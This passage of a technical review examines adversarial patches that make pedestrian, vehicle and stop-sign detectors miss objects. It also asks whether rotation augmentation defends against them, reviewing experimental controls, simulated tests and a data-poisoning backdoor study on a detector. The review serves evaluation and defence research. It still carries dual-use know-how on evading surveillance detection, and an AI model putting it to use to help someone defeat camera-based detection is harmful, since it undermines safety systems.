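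Bagley and colleagues expected detection scores to form a V-shaped graph, lowest head-on and higher towards the sides. The results followed this pattern only roughly and inconsistently. Some patches still lowered the score at the most extreme angles tested, despite looking narrower and distorted. The superpixel patches generally did better than AdvPatch, an earlier design for hiding people.

There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to pedestrians. A cardboard cut-out turned by 45° just looks narrower, whereas a real person who turns shows the camera an arm, a shoulder and the side of the face. A screen also emits its own light, so it avoids the colour errors and shading of a printed sheet. Bagley and colleagues also tried the patches on real people and describe partial success over a range of poses, but they write in the caption to those images that the patches failed in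 most cases where the person moved or turned.

The most recent of these tests covers a narrower range of angles. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch 24 cm square on people facing the camera and turned 30° to each side. They ran 20 trials for each combination of angle and distance, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The patch worked best head-on, and they describe its success at ±30° as acceptable.

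With 20 trials, each one changes the ASR by five percentage points. A fall from 16 successes to 12 would lower the rate from 80% to 60%, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance. The test can therefore show that a patch still works at 30°, but it is too small to measure a modest loss precisely. All three distances are also short for a surveillance camera, and the results from Tan and colleagues suggest that distance can make a patch fail even when it faces the camera.

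### Separating a weaker patch from a less visible person

A detector may miss people more often from the side even when they wear no patch. If the evaluator counts every miss as a successful attack, the patch gets credit for misses that would have happened anyway. To separate the causes, the evaluator needs to photograph the same person at every angle without a patch, with a random patch of the same size, and with the adversarial patch. If *m* is the share of images in which the detector misses the person at angle θ, then

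$$m_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-m_{\text{none}}(\theta)=\underbrace{m_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-m_{\text{random}}(\theta)}_{\text{effect of the pattern}}+\underbrace{m_{\text{random}}(\theta)-m_{\text{none}}(\theta)}_{\text{effect of covering the person}}$$

The following invented figures show how much the controls can change the conclusion.

| Angle | Missed without patch | Missed with random patch | Missed with adversarial patch | Effect of the pattern |
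|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2% | 5% | 70% | 65 points |
| 60° | 25% | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

Turning the patch removes more than two-thirds of its pattern's effect, but the plain ASR falls only from 70% to 55%. The ASR stays high because the detector now also misses many people who wear a random patch or none. The same problem would affect a test of rotation augmentation, so a fair comparison of two detectors needs the rates with the adversarial patch, a random patch and no patch for both at each angle.

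The physical tests differ in which of these controls they report:

| Test | What turned | Controls in the angle test |
|---|---|---|
| Schack and colleagues, local patch | patch only | confidence without a patch, with the object in its fixed position |
| Tan and colleagues | wearer and patch | none reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | person only, with the patch facing the camera | ordinary picture at every angle |
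| Bagley and colleagues | cut-out and screen | blank screen and random noise |
| Yan and colleagues | wearer and patch | none reported for each angle |

In their other physical tests, Tan and colleagues included a second pedestrian without an adversarial T-shirt, and they show examples in which the detectors found that person but missed the wearer. This makes a general failure of the detector less likely, but it doesn't establish how often the detector would have missed the wearer at the same angle in a plain shirt. Yan and colleagues likewise report that the detector found people without patches, but they don't give a rate for each angle.

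Zhou and colleagues' tests included the ordinary picture as a control. In a larger set of 9,681 images, taken at several angles and distances, people holding that picture went undetected 5.0% of the time. One of the adversarial patches reached only 8.3%, so most of its apparent successes might have occurred with any picture of that size. The two versions of their own patch had a much clearer effect, at 22.6% and 26.3%. These rates are averages over all the angles, so we cannot tell from them how the gap changes as a person turns.

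Bagley and colleagues had the best controls for isolating the pattern's effect, because the blank screen and the random noise covered exactly the same part of the cut-out as the adversarial patches. They did not test an uncovered cut-out in the same way, so their setup is less useful for measuring the effect of covering the cut-out.

### Simulated and reconstructed scenes

A simulator makes it easy to repeat a view with exactly the same angle, light and pose, which is difficult when photographing a real person. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. The attacks include patches on people and traffic signs, and patterns that cover whole vehicles. For each scene, they rendered a clean version, one with random noise and versions with the adversarial patterns, all from identical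 camera positions. They could change the camera's direction and height relative to the object while keeping the weather and the sun's position fixed.

Lian and colleagues also define ASR in a way that allows for objects that are harder to detect from some angles:

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *M* is a detection score, such as mAP or average recall, on the attacked or the clean images. Suppose a car's recall under attack is 0.4 from both the front and the side. If its clean recall is 0.8 from the front and 0.5 from the side, the ASR is 50% from the front but 20% from the side. The attacked score alone would suggest that the pattern worked equally well from both directions. The formula still counts any effect of covering the object as part of the attack, so the random-noise images are useful as a second control.

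Unlike simulated streets, Yuan and Zhang's test scene reproduces a real place. They photograph the place from many positions and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as many small, partly transparent coloured blobs. They then attach a fixed patch to a surface in the reconstruction and render the scene from new viewpoints. They call the set of viewpoints, distances and other conditions in which the attack succeeds its operational envelope. This is more informative than a single maximum angle, because a patch turned by the same angle may work at one distance and fail at another.

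Yuan and Zhang compared their renderings with matching photographs of physical patches in seven real scenes. Their method scored 99.30% for agreement with the overall physical success rate, while the usual digital method, which warps a flat patch and pastes it into an image, scored 93.54%. The flat method's error was much larger in close views from a steep angle, where it could predict a high success rate even though the physical patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can stay too clear and complete in the image when the real one would be slanted, partly hidden or very small.

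Schack and colleagues found matching angle limits in their printed and digital tests, but that doesn't rule out this problem. They tested one fixed scene, and even there the digital patch was stronger. Especially at steep angles, a digital test could make a defence seem necessary when the physical patch doesn't require one.

Yuan and Zhang then tested patches against both classifiers and detectors in 59 reconstructed scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Attacks that succeeded in the original view often failed outside a narrow range of positions. Lennon and colleagues similarly found a cutoff in yaw when they simulated a patch against a classifier. In the driving scenes, the range could also depend on the direction of view and on the model, so the uneven results from turning a patch left or right on a tabletop may not be specific to that experiment. Patches worked across more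 of each scene when the attacker optimised them over realistic changes of geometry, with no change to the models' training.

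## What have tests of rotation-trained models found?

A limited literature search found no study that trained the same detector with and without random rotation and then attacked both versions with printed or digital adversarial patches, though one may exist. Many published rotation results come from rotating the patch instead of the training images. Schack and colleagues, for example, rotated a printed patch in front of an unchanged detector. The studies closest to such a test combine rotation with other training changes, test classifiers instead of detectors, or use an attack without a patch.

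The gap may be partly due to how developers train their models. *Just Rotate it* surveyed the training of common benchmark classifiers and detectors and reports that none used rotation augmentation. Where researchers did rotate training images, they stayed within 30° of upright. An off-the-shelf detector has therefore probably never trained on rotated images, and anyone testing an attack on it would have to train a second detector to measure the effect of rotation augmentation.

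### One detector trained with and without augmentation

The closest experiment is a side test by Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) in *IPG*, a paper mainly about generating many patches quickly. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on COCO in the ordinary way, then again with three kinds of augmentation: multiplication (presumably of pixel values), affine transformations, and dropout that replaced parts of the image with random noise. An affine transformation can shift, resize, slant or rotate an image. Lee and colleagues don't say which of these they used and give no angles, so rotation may have played only a small part, or none.

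They optimised 25 hiding patches for each detector and pasted them into images digitally, so the augmented detector faced an adaptive attack.

| Training | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | mAP averaged over IoUs of 0.5 to 0.95 | Recall without patch | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.658 | 0.470 | 0.596 | 60.0% |
| Augmented | 0.603 | 0.465 | 0.603 | 59.3% |

The augmented detector's ASR was 0.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary detector's. The ordinary detector's own ASR fell by slightly more, 0.8 points, when Lee and colleagues generated each patch from 450 images instead of 550. They report no repeated training runs and no spread across the 25 patches, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

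Even this small gain may have nothing to do with the patches. Lee and colleagues define ASR as one minus the share of objects that the detector finds, so it includes objects that the detector would have missed anyway. According to the recall figures, the ordinary detector missed 40.4% of objects without a patch and the augmented one missed 39.7%. If the recall and ASR figures were measured at the same confidence threshold and on similar images, which the paper doesn't confirm, the patches added 19.6 percentage points of missed objects for both detectors. The difference in ASR would then come entirely from slightly better detection on clean images.

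Many of the misses also occur because the patches cover the objects. In a separate test of the ordinary detector, the attack success rate was 52.5% with random noise and 62.1% with adversarial patches. Lee and colleagues don't give a random-noise figure for the augmented detector, so we can't compare the effect of the adversarial pattern itself on the two models.

The augmentation lowered mAP on clean images by 5.5 points at an IoU of 0.5. The average over all ten IoU requirements fell by only 0.5 points, so scores at the nine stricter requirements hardly changed on average. Poor relabelling after rotation probably isn't the cause, because oversized training boxes would have lowered the strict scores most.

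This experiment is evidence that a general augmentation package gives little protection when the attacker can make new patches. It can't separate the effect of rotation from that of the other augmentations, and it doesn't show whether patches made for the ordinary detector would have failed against the detector trained with augmentation.

### Classifiers facing ready-made patches

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested 127 classifiers, including a model trained specifically on rotations. They wanted a quick way to compare classifiers without optimising a new patch for each one. They made ten patches, each meant to force a particular answer such as "banana" or "cup", and optimised them on three older classifiers together: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. Each patch covered about 5% of the image. They pasted every patch into 5,000 photographs, shifting it and rotating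 it by up to 22.5° either way, but kept the photographs upright.

One of those classifiers came from Engstrom and colleagues' work on rotations and shifts. The table compares it with three ordinary classifiers and the two other models that Pintor and colleagues chose to represent augmentation. The share of accuracy kept is the accuracy with a patch divided by the accuracy without one.

| Classifier | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Share kept | Patch forced its chosen answer |
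|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 69.7% | 46.9% | 67% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet, ordinary | 73.7% | 54.1% | 73% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 41.2% | 59% | 10.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues' model | 68.4% | 49.5% | 72% | 3.6% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' model | 76.9% | 63.2% | 82% | 2.0% |
| Zhang's model | 56.6% | 19.1% | 34% | 9.3% |

The rotation-trained model did better than two of the ordinary classifiers and slightly worse than the third. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation training, because the models may also differ in architecture. Pintor and colleagues don't include a version of Engstrom and colleagues' model trained without rotations. They also don't say whether the version they used was trained on random rotations or with the stronger method, which trains on the worst of ten.

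Differences in architecture could easily be larger than any effect of augmentation. Zhang's model had the worst result in the table, but it may be a modified AlexNet, since its accuracy without a patch is almost the same as AlexNet's 56.2%. If so, it belongs to a family that the patches were made to fool, and the fair comparison is with AlexNet, which kept only 20% of its accuracy. Augmentation would then appear to have helped.

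Pintor and colleagues conclude that data augmentation does not generally improve robustness to patches. Their results support this for the mixed group of models they tested, but not for rotation specifically. They also tried random patches on all 127 models and found that accuracy with a random patch was close to a linear function of accuracy without one. The relationship was looser for adversarial patches, so these patches did more than cover part of the image. However, the published table has no random-patch score for the rotation-trained model, so for that model the effect of covering part of the image can't be separated from the patch's adversarial effect.

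The last column is only partly relevant to hiding attacks, which need the detector to fail but not to give a particular wrong answer. A patch can make a classifier wrong without producing the answer the attacker wanted. Pintor and colleagues also tested three classifiers adversarially trained against small pixel changes, and the patches forced the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.5% of the time, but the classifiers kept only 72% to 79% of their accuracy. Pintor and colleagues describe their method as approximate because they did not optimise patches for each model they tested. A low success rate may therefore mean only that a patch transferred badly.

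Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, used the same ten patches for a different task, detecting whether an image contains a patch. In their system, a vision transformer, a type of neural network, turns the image into a list of features, and a simple classifier labels it as clean or patched. They trained the classifier on clean images and images with one of the patches, then tested it on images with the other nine. They also tested it on images with added visual noise, which was absent from the training images.

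Kumar and Agarwal compared their unaugmented version with three kinds of augmentation. RandAugment applies changes drawn at random from a list that normally includes rotation. Cutout blanks out part of the image without rotating it. The third combines strong changes to colour and geometry. They give no rotation angles.

| Training | Accuracy on new patches | Accuracy on new patches with noise |
|---|---|---|
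| No added augmentation | 85% | 80% |
| RandAugment | 86% | 78% |
| Cutout | 83% | 81% |
| Strong colour and geometry | 86% | 81% |

The scores in each column are within three points of each other. The choice of training patch mattered far more. On COCO images, average accuracy on new patches ranged from 73% to 86% depending on which patch Kumar and Agarwal used for training. The two packages that probably included rotation scored slightly higher than Cutout on new patches, but neither beat it on noisy images.

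A classifier of this kind could warn an operator about a suspicious image, but it wouldn't change how the person detector responds to the patch, so even a larger improvement would not have made the patch weaker. Kumar and Agarwal also didn't optimise any patches to evade their classifier, so the scores don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows about it.

### Rotation training against a backdoor

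*Just Rotate it* is the only one of these studies that varied the rotation range in a detector's training while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. However, it tested a backdoor attack rather than a patch. In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts some of the training data, which a patch attacker doesn't do, so that the model learns a false rule such as "a bottle tilted by 30° is a person". The attacker can then trigger the error just by tilting a bottle.

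The experiment used YOLOR, a relative of the YOLO detectors, and PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. To plant the backdoor, the researchers cut bottles out of other photographs, turned them by a chosen trigger angle and pasted them into upright training images. For the misclassification attack, they labelled each turned bottle as a person. For the hiding attack, they gave it no label, so that the detector would learn to ignore it. They then trained the detector while rotating whole images by up to 15°, 30° or 45° in either direction. The table gives the share of turned bottles that the detector reported as people or missed.

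| Attack and trigger angle | No rotation | Up to 15° | Up to 30° | Up to 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification, 15° | 99.0% | 96.2% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Misclassification, 30° | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Misclassification, 45° | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Misclassification, 90° | 94.2% | 90.9% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Hiding, 15° | 84.5% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| Hiding, 30° | 92.0% | 82.5% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
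| Hiding, 45° | 92.1% | 93.1% | 80.1% | 76.6% |
| Hiding, 90° | 94.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 87.9% |

The paper gives the poisoning rate for these results as 0.01%, but it was probably 1%, because the figures without rotation are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for 1%.

*Just Rotate it* describes rotation augmentation as having limited success against misclassification and insufficient against hiding, but it reduced hiding more. The success of the hiding attack with a 30° trigger fell by 30 points, whereas misclassification never fell by more than about five points. The augmentation was insufficient against hiding in the sense that most of the turned bottles remained hidden.

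Some of those bottles would have gone undetected even without a backdoor. A detector trained on clean data without rotation missed 36.4% of bottles turned by 15°, 49.1% at 30°, 59.3% at 45° and 79.7% at 90°. The backdoored detector trained with the widest augmentation missed 8 to 22 percentage points more. The backdoor's remaining effect may be larger than this difference, because a clean detector trained with rotation would probably miss fewer turned bottles, but the researchers didn't report results for one.

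Augmentation also made the backdoored detector worse at detecting upright bottles. With the 15° misclassification trigger, it correctly found 69.0% of them when trained without rotation, but only 28.3% when trained with rotations of up to 45°. This is probably because the software rotated the corrupted images along with the clean ones. If a bottle leans 15° to the right and the whole image is rotated 15° to the left, the bottle ends up upright but is still labelled "person", so the detector learns the wrong label for ordinary bottles. This problem would not arise with a patch attack, which does not corrupt the training data.

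The classification tests in the same paper had different results. When the attack used rotated stop signs, training with rotations of up to 45° cut its success rate to zero for triggers of 15°, 30° and 45°, but a 90° trigger still worked 93.7% of the time. In another version of the attack, which used many kinds of sign and a 30° trigger, augmentation shifted the range of angles at which the attack succeeded at least half the time from 25–45° to 65–80°.

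*Just Rotate it* suggests that the defence failed on the detector because augmentation rotates the whole image, while the attacker rotates only the object. The bottle keeps its angle relative to the table and walls however far the image turns, so the detector can still recognise the trigger. The same mismatch applies to a patch pinned on at an angle.

The study is less useful for predicting how well a patch would work. Its trigger is itself a rotation, so rotating the training images directly interferes with the rule the attacker planted. A patch doesn't depend on such a rule, so the defence could work better or worse against it. The effect on normal accuracy is more likely to carry over. In every version of the attack, training with rotations of up to 45° lowered the detector's average precision across the dataset by about two points.

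### Detectors that look straight down

Photographs taken from directly overhead show cars and other objects at many in-plane angles, even if the developer never rotates an image. If training on many orientations were enough to protect a detector from patches, we would expect overhead detectors to resist them well.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained YOLOv3 to find cars using the COWC dataset of overhead car images. They describe no random rotation in that training, but they did rotate the patch by up to 20° while optimising it. They printed patches for car roofs and long strips to lay on the ground around a car, then filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone.

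Du and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the detector's average objectness score for a car with the patch by its average score without one. Objectness is YOLOv3's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object of any kind. The ratio ranged from 0.197 to 0.748, so the patches reduced the score by between 25% and 80%. They worked despite whatever range of orientations the training images contained.

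Du and colleagues didn't train a detector only on cars facing one way, so we can't tell whether the patches would have worked even better against one. Their physical results also varied with conditions unrelated to training. In the car park, the ratio was 0.208 for a blue car in the shade, 0.509 for a grey car in the sun and 0.746 for a white car in the sun. The blue car was tested there only in the shade and the other two only in the sun, so the effects of colour and lighting can't be separated.

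Some of the reduction may also come simply from covering the roof. In digital tests of the car-park scene, a random pattern on the roof reduced objectness by 51%, compared with 88% for the adversarial pattern. The physical tests did not include a random pattern for comparison. For the white car, the printed adversarial patch reduced objectness by only 25%, less than the random pattern did in the digital tests.

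Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also attacked a YOLOv3 detector trained on COWC. They too rotated the patch during optimisation, but that doesn't show whether the detector was trained on rotated images. Their physical ratios for roof patches, 0.197 to 0.343, span exactly the range Du and colleagues reported for their street scene, and the patch dimensions are also the same. Unless the two sets of figures come from separate footage, they should count as one result.

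Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They printed patches made with Lee and Kolter's method, put them on the roof of a Jeep and on the ground beside its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone in the Californian desert. They tested four versions of Faster R-CNN, one used as supplied and three trained further on different sets of overhead images, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

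The detectors' experience of many orientations may not explain this failure. Hartnett and colleagues list no rotation augmentation in their account of the further training, and one of their detectors was trained on COWC, the same collection that Du and colleagues used. The two studies also differ in many other ways.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
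| Random changes to the patch during optimisation | rotation, size, brightness, contrast and noise | size, for one patch only |
| Images used to optimise the patch | from the same street or car park | from other places |
| Printed roof patch | 1.19 m by 0.84 m | 1.22 m square |
| Camera height | 40 m or 60 m | mostly about 120 m |
| Result in print | objectness down by 25% to 80% | no visible effect |

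Size alone could explain the difference. Hartnett and colleagues made some of their patches on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. A patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. When they shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its original size, it no longer had any effect. Randomly varying the size of one patch during optimisation didn't noticeably help.

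Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false detections, so printing hadn't destroyed the pattern. A phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached produced none, and Hartnett and colleagues suggest that scale or lighting could be responsible. The Jeep's direction may also have contributed, because a roof patch turns with the vehicle and these patches were optimised without rotation.

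Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests are the strongest reason not to credit the detectors' training for the failure of the printed patches. On the COWC test images, the larger adversarial patch reduced the detector's mAP from 0.45 to 0.00, while a random patch of the same size reduced it only to 0.27. On images from a low-flying drone, the corresponding detector's mAP fell from 0.71 to 0.02 with the adversarial patch and did not fall with the random one. A digital patch also worked when they pasted it into their own footage of the desert scene where the printed patches had failed.

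## What if the attacker prepares for rotation?

An attacker can respond to a rotation-trained detector with an adaptive attack, or rotate the patch during optimisation to prepare it for a moving camera or wearer. Most studies of the second approach tested it on models with no special protection.

We can write the contest between developer and attacker as a min-max problem. The attacker maximises L(θ, δ), the average error of a detector with parameters θ on images that contain the patch δ.

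A developer who wanted the best possible protection against patches would look for

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\delta\ L(\theta,\delta)$$

The inner maximum is the error caused by the attacker's best patch for a given detector, and the outer minimum picks the detector for which that error is smallest. With rotation augmentation, the developer instead finds parameters θ_rot that work well on clean rotated images and fixes them. The attacker then looks for the patch δ that maximises L(θ_rot, δ). The training does not aim to reduce this maximum, though it may do so as a side effect.

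Many tests use an older patch, δ_old, made for some other model. For any such patch,

$$L(\theta_{\text{rot}},\delta_{\text{old}})\ \le\ \max_\delta\ L(\theta_{\text{rot}},\delta)$$

Testing with the older patch therefore gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do, and the true figure may be far higher. In such a test, the developer also trains the detector after the attacker has chosen a pattern, rather than before. That order is realistic if the attacker has no access to the detector, or if the operator retrains it when the patch is already in use. The operator's advantage then lasts until the attacker prints a new patch.

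### Patches made for another model

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, measured how much the choice of patch matters. They made patches for several detectors, pasted them digitally onto people in photographs, and tested every patch against every detector. The table gives average precision (AP) for people, out of 100, for the standard YOLOv3 and for a copy they retrained from scratch. R50-C4 is a version of Faster R-CNN.

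| Patch | YOLOv3 | Retrained YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| Plain grey | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| Made for R50-C4 | 57.6 | 48.3 |
| Made for YOLOv2 | 18.1 | 25.7 |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 17.8 | 36.1 |

The R50-C4 patch lowered the standard YOLOv3's AP by only 8 points more than a grey patch did, while the patch made for YOLOv3 lowered it by 48 points more. YOLOv3 had no defence in either case. If a developer had added a worthless defence and tested it only on the R50-C4 patch, the defence would have seemed to work. But the YOLOv2 patch was almost as effective as YOLOv3's own, so an evaluator can't assume that a patch made for another detector will be weak.

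The retrained copy also shows how retraining alone can make a detector look more robust. It was 7 points worse than the original on clean images, but its AP with the YOLOv3 patch was 18 points higher, twice the original's. If the developer had rotated the images during that retraining, rotation might have got the credit for the gain. Wu and colleagues made no patch for the copy, so we can't tell whether it was really harder to fool. The other three detectors they copied showed no such benefit, since the patches made for the originals worked at least as well on the copies.

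To isolate the effect of rotation augmentation, an evaluator therefore needs to retrain a second detector without it and make new patches for both detectors. Lee and colleagues used this design to test a combination of augmentations.

### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Researchers once hoped that changes of viewpoint would protect detectors without special training. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that the camera on a car approaching a doctored stop sign records it from many distances and angles, and that the attack would fail in most of them. The detector could then recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over the video frames.

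In one experiment, 100 photographs of stop signs were altered to fool YOLO, printed on A4 paper and photographed again from two distances. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by one of the stronger attacks. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. But the detector already missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, which left less room for an attack to lower the detection rate.

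One attack became stronger with distance, so a change of viewpoint doesn't always favour the defender. The attack used 30 signs altered to fool a sign classifier. It lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that its coarser pattern was easier to pick up from farther away.

They had much less evidence about angle. They moved a camera around one altered sign at a distance of about 20 cm, and YOLO misclassified it as a toilet in two frames at one angle and detected it correctly at the others. They described this as a simple experiment and called for a fuller one. More importantly, they hadn't optimised any of their attacks to survive a change of viewpoint. They asked whether anyone could make an attack that worked under most viewing conditions.

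Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. In his example, a classifier called an altered picture of a cat a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right answer. He then optimised the picture over random changes of size, and later over rotations and shifts as well. The new versions kept fooling the classifier across the whole range.

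Athalye and colleagues extended this reply to physical objects with a 3D-printed turtle. They optimised it over every rotation, but varied the simulated camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. The turtle also fooled a classifier, not a detector. It therefore answered the argument about angles well, but left open most of the argument about distance, for which Lu and colleagues had the better evidence.

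Later that year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on videos of signs that another team had made to fool two classifiers. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifiers had received small images cropped closely around the sign, and Lu and colleagues argued that this cropping removed most of the effect of distance and slant. They concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune. The other team had never optimised the signs against a detector, so the test had the weakness described above.

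Three of the same four researchers produced such an attack within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed stop signs as the camera approached them, and looked for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across frames from 12 videos. When the patterns were pasted digitally into new videos, they reliably fooled Faster R-CNN and also fooled YOLO. They had to change the sign's appearance heavily, though a tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single image.

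The printed versions were less successful. Two of the three signs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which had a much more extreme pattern, did better, although Lu and colleagues note that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

Two further studies attacked stop-sign detection in 2018. *ShapeShifter* describes changes to the sign that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* extended a method for attacking classifiers after finding that its physical changes were insufficient for detectors. The resulting posters and stickers made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and perspectives. Detectors had seemed protected partly because they were tested with attacks designed for classifiers.

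### The cost of working at many angles

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) found that patches optimised over a wider range of in-plane rotation had a lower peak success rate but a higher average across all angles. They widened the range in steps of 36° either way and made patches for 100 target classes. They then pasted the patches at random positions into 512 photographs and tested them at angles around the full circle.

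This was a digital test of patch-side rotation against a ResNet50 classifier trained in the ordinary way. Fendley and colleagues suggest that changing part of the patch may help at one angle but hurt at another, so the optimisation settles on a pattern that works moderately well at all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow-range patch succeeds 80% of the time within 20° of upright and 10% of the time otherwise, while a wide-range patch succeeds 50% of the time at every angle.

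| Angles at which the camera sees the patch | Narrow-range patch | Wide-range patch |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20° of upright | 80% | 50% |
| Evenly spread over the full circle | 18% | 50% |

An attacker who faces a fixed street camera can use the narrow-range patch and keep its 80% success rate. Against a drone that may approach from any direction, the attacker does better with the wide-range patch, but its success rate is only 50%. How much success the attacker gives up depends on where the camera is and how it moves, and rotating the training images doesn't change either of these.

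Rotation augmentation might even make it easier for an attacker to prepare for camera rolls, because a patch optimised for one roll works at all of them if the detector handles rolls perfectly. Lu and colleagues raised a similar possibility in their paper on the classifier-made signs, that training a network on different views of an object might lead it to make the same errors across those views. They considered this unproven.

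Wu and colleagues tested whether preparing a patch for varied conditions helps in the physical world. They printed ten posters and photographed people holding them at 15 places, from two distances and with the poster at two heights, taking 60 photographs of each poster. One poster carried a YOLOv2 patch optimised over random changes of brightness, contrast, rotation, position and shear, as well as resizing. Another carried a YOLOv2 patch optimised with only resizing.

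The patch optimised with transformations lowered AP more, but its advantage was smaller when Wu and colleagues measured success rates. They counted a full success when the detector drew no box on the person and a partial success when the box covered less than half of the person. AP can also fall when a patch only lowers the confidence of a correct box or adds wrong boxes with higher confidence, even though the person is still detected. The transformations therefore helped less with avoiding detection altogether than the AP results suggest.

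We can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from rotation, because the patch was trained with either all five kinds of change or none. Wu and colleagues also don't report testing the posters at a range of angles, so rotation may have had little chance to help. They held one poster upside down and it performed poorly, which they took as evidence that the pattern exploits something specific in the detector. The result also shows that their random rotations, whose range they don't give, hadn't prepared the patch for a half-turn.

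More preparation can also make a patch worse. Another poster's patch, optimised with simulated crumpling as well, did worse than the one without it. Wu and colleagues think the extra distortion made the optimisation harder.

An attacker with more equipment can avoid the compromise by using several patches. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, attached flat screens to a car and showed a different pattern for each camera position. YOLOv2 failed to detect the car in up to 90% of video frames over a wide range of viewing angles. Hoory and colleagues switched the patterns by hand, so a real attacker would also need a way to track the camera.

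### Random changes at test time

An operator can also transform each image at random just before the model sees it. A common version makes several copies, changes each one differently and averages the model's answers. For a detector, the operator would also have to turn the boxes back before combining them. If r is the operator's random change, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t,\,r}\left[J\big(h_\theta(r(A(\delta,x,t))),\,r(y)\big)\right]$$

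The attacker can't predict the rotation r but can average over it, as EOT averages over viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues concluded from their results that defences based on random input transformations are not secure.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) showed that a weak test can badly overstate how well such a defence works. They rebuilt BaRT, a published defence that applies a series of random changes to each image. The original evaluation used learned approximations of these changes to compute the attack. The rebuilt classifier was 52.3% accurate under that kind of attack, but 25.2% accurate when they used the exact calculations wherever these were available.

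They then built the strongest version they could from a pool of 33 kinds of change, five of them geometric, and attacked it in several ways. The attacks could alter every pixel by up to 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and by up to 8/255 on CIFAR10. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with averaging over the changes | 85.5% | 61.1% |
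| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The defended model is the same in every row. An evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have reported that the Imagenette classifier lost less than four points, and even ordinary EOT, which accounts for the random changes, made it look fairly robust. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to noise. Each random draw points the attacker in a slightly different direction, and their attack reduced this variation, so the search made steadier progress.

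The defence still helped somewhat on CIFAR10, where an ordinary classifier scored 0% under attack. But a classifier with standard adversarial training and no random changes reached 45.3%. Combining adversarial training with the random changes raised the CIFAR10 score from 29.9% to 41.3%, but the Imagenette score only from 6.3% to 8.7%. Sitawarin and colleagues think the attack they could run during training was too weak. It ran for 50 steps, while the full attack needed more than a thousand before its effect levelled off.

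The warning about evaluation also applies to rotation augmentation. Optimising a new patch on the defended detector gives only a lower limit on the damage if the search stops early or uses a poor method. The accuracy figures don't carry over, because they come from classifiers attacked with faint changes to the whole image, and rotation was only one of many transformations in the pool.

A detector that uses rotation only in training also lacks the noise that hindered the weaker attacks. Once its parameters are fixed, it normally gives the same output for the same image. The attacker still has to allow for movement of the camera and the patch, but not for r, the random rotation chosen by the operator. Training-time rotation therefore gives the attacker one fewer obstacle than test-time rotation, but it also makes the detector easier to evaluate properly.

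## Why are large out-of-plane rotations the hard case?

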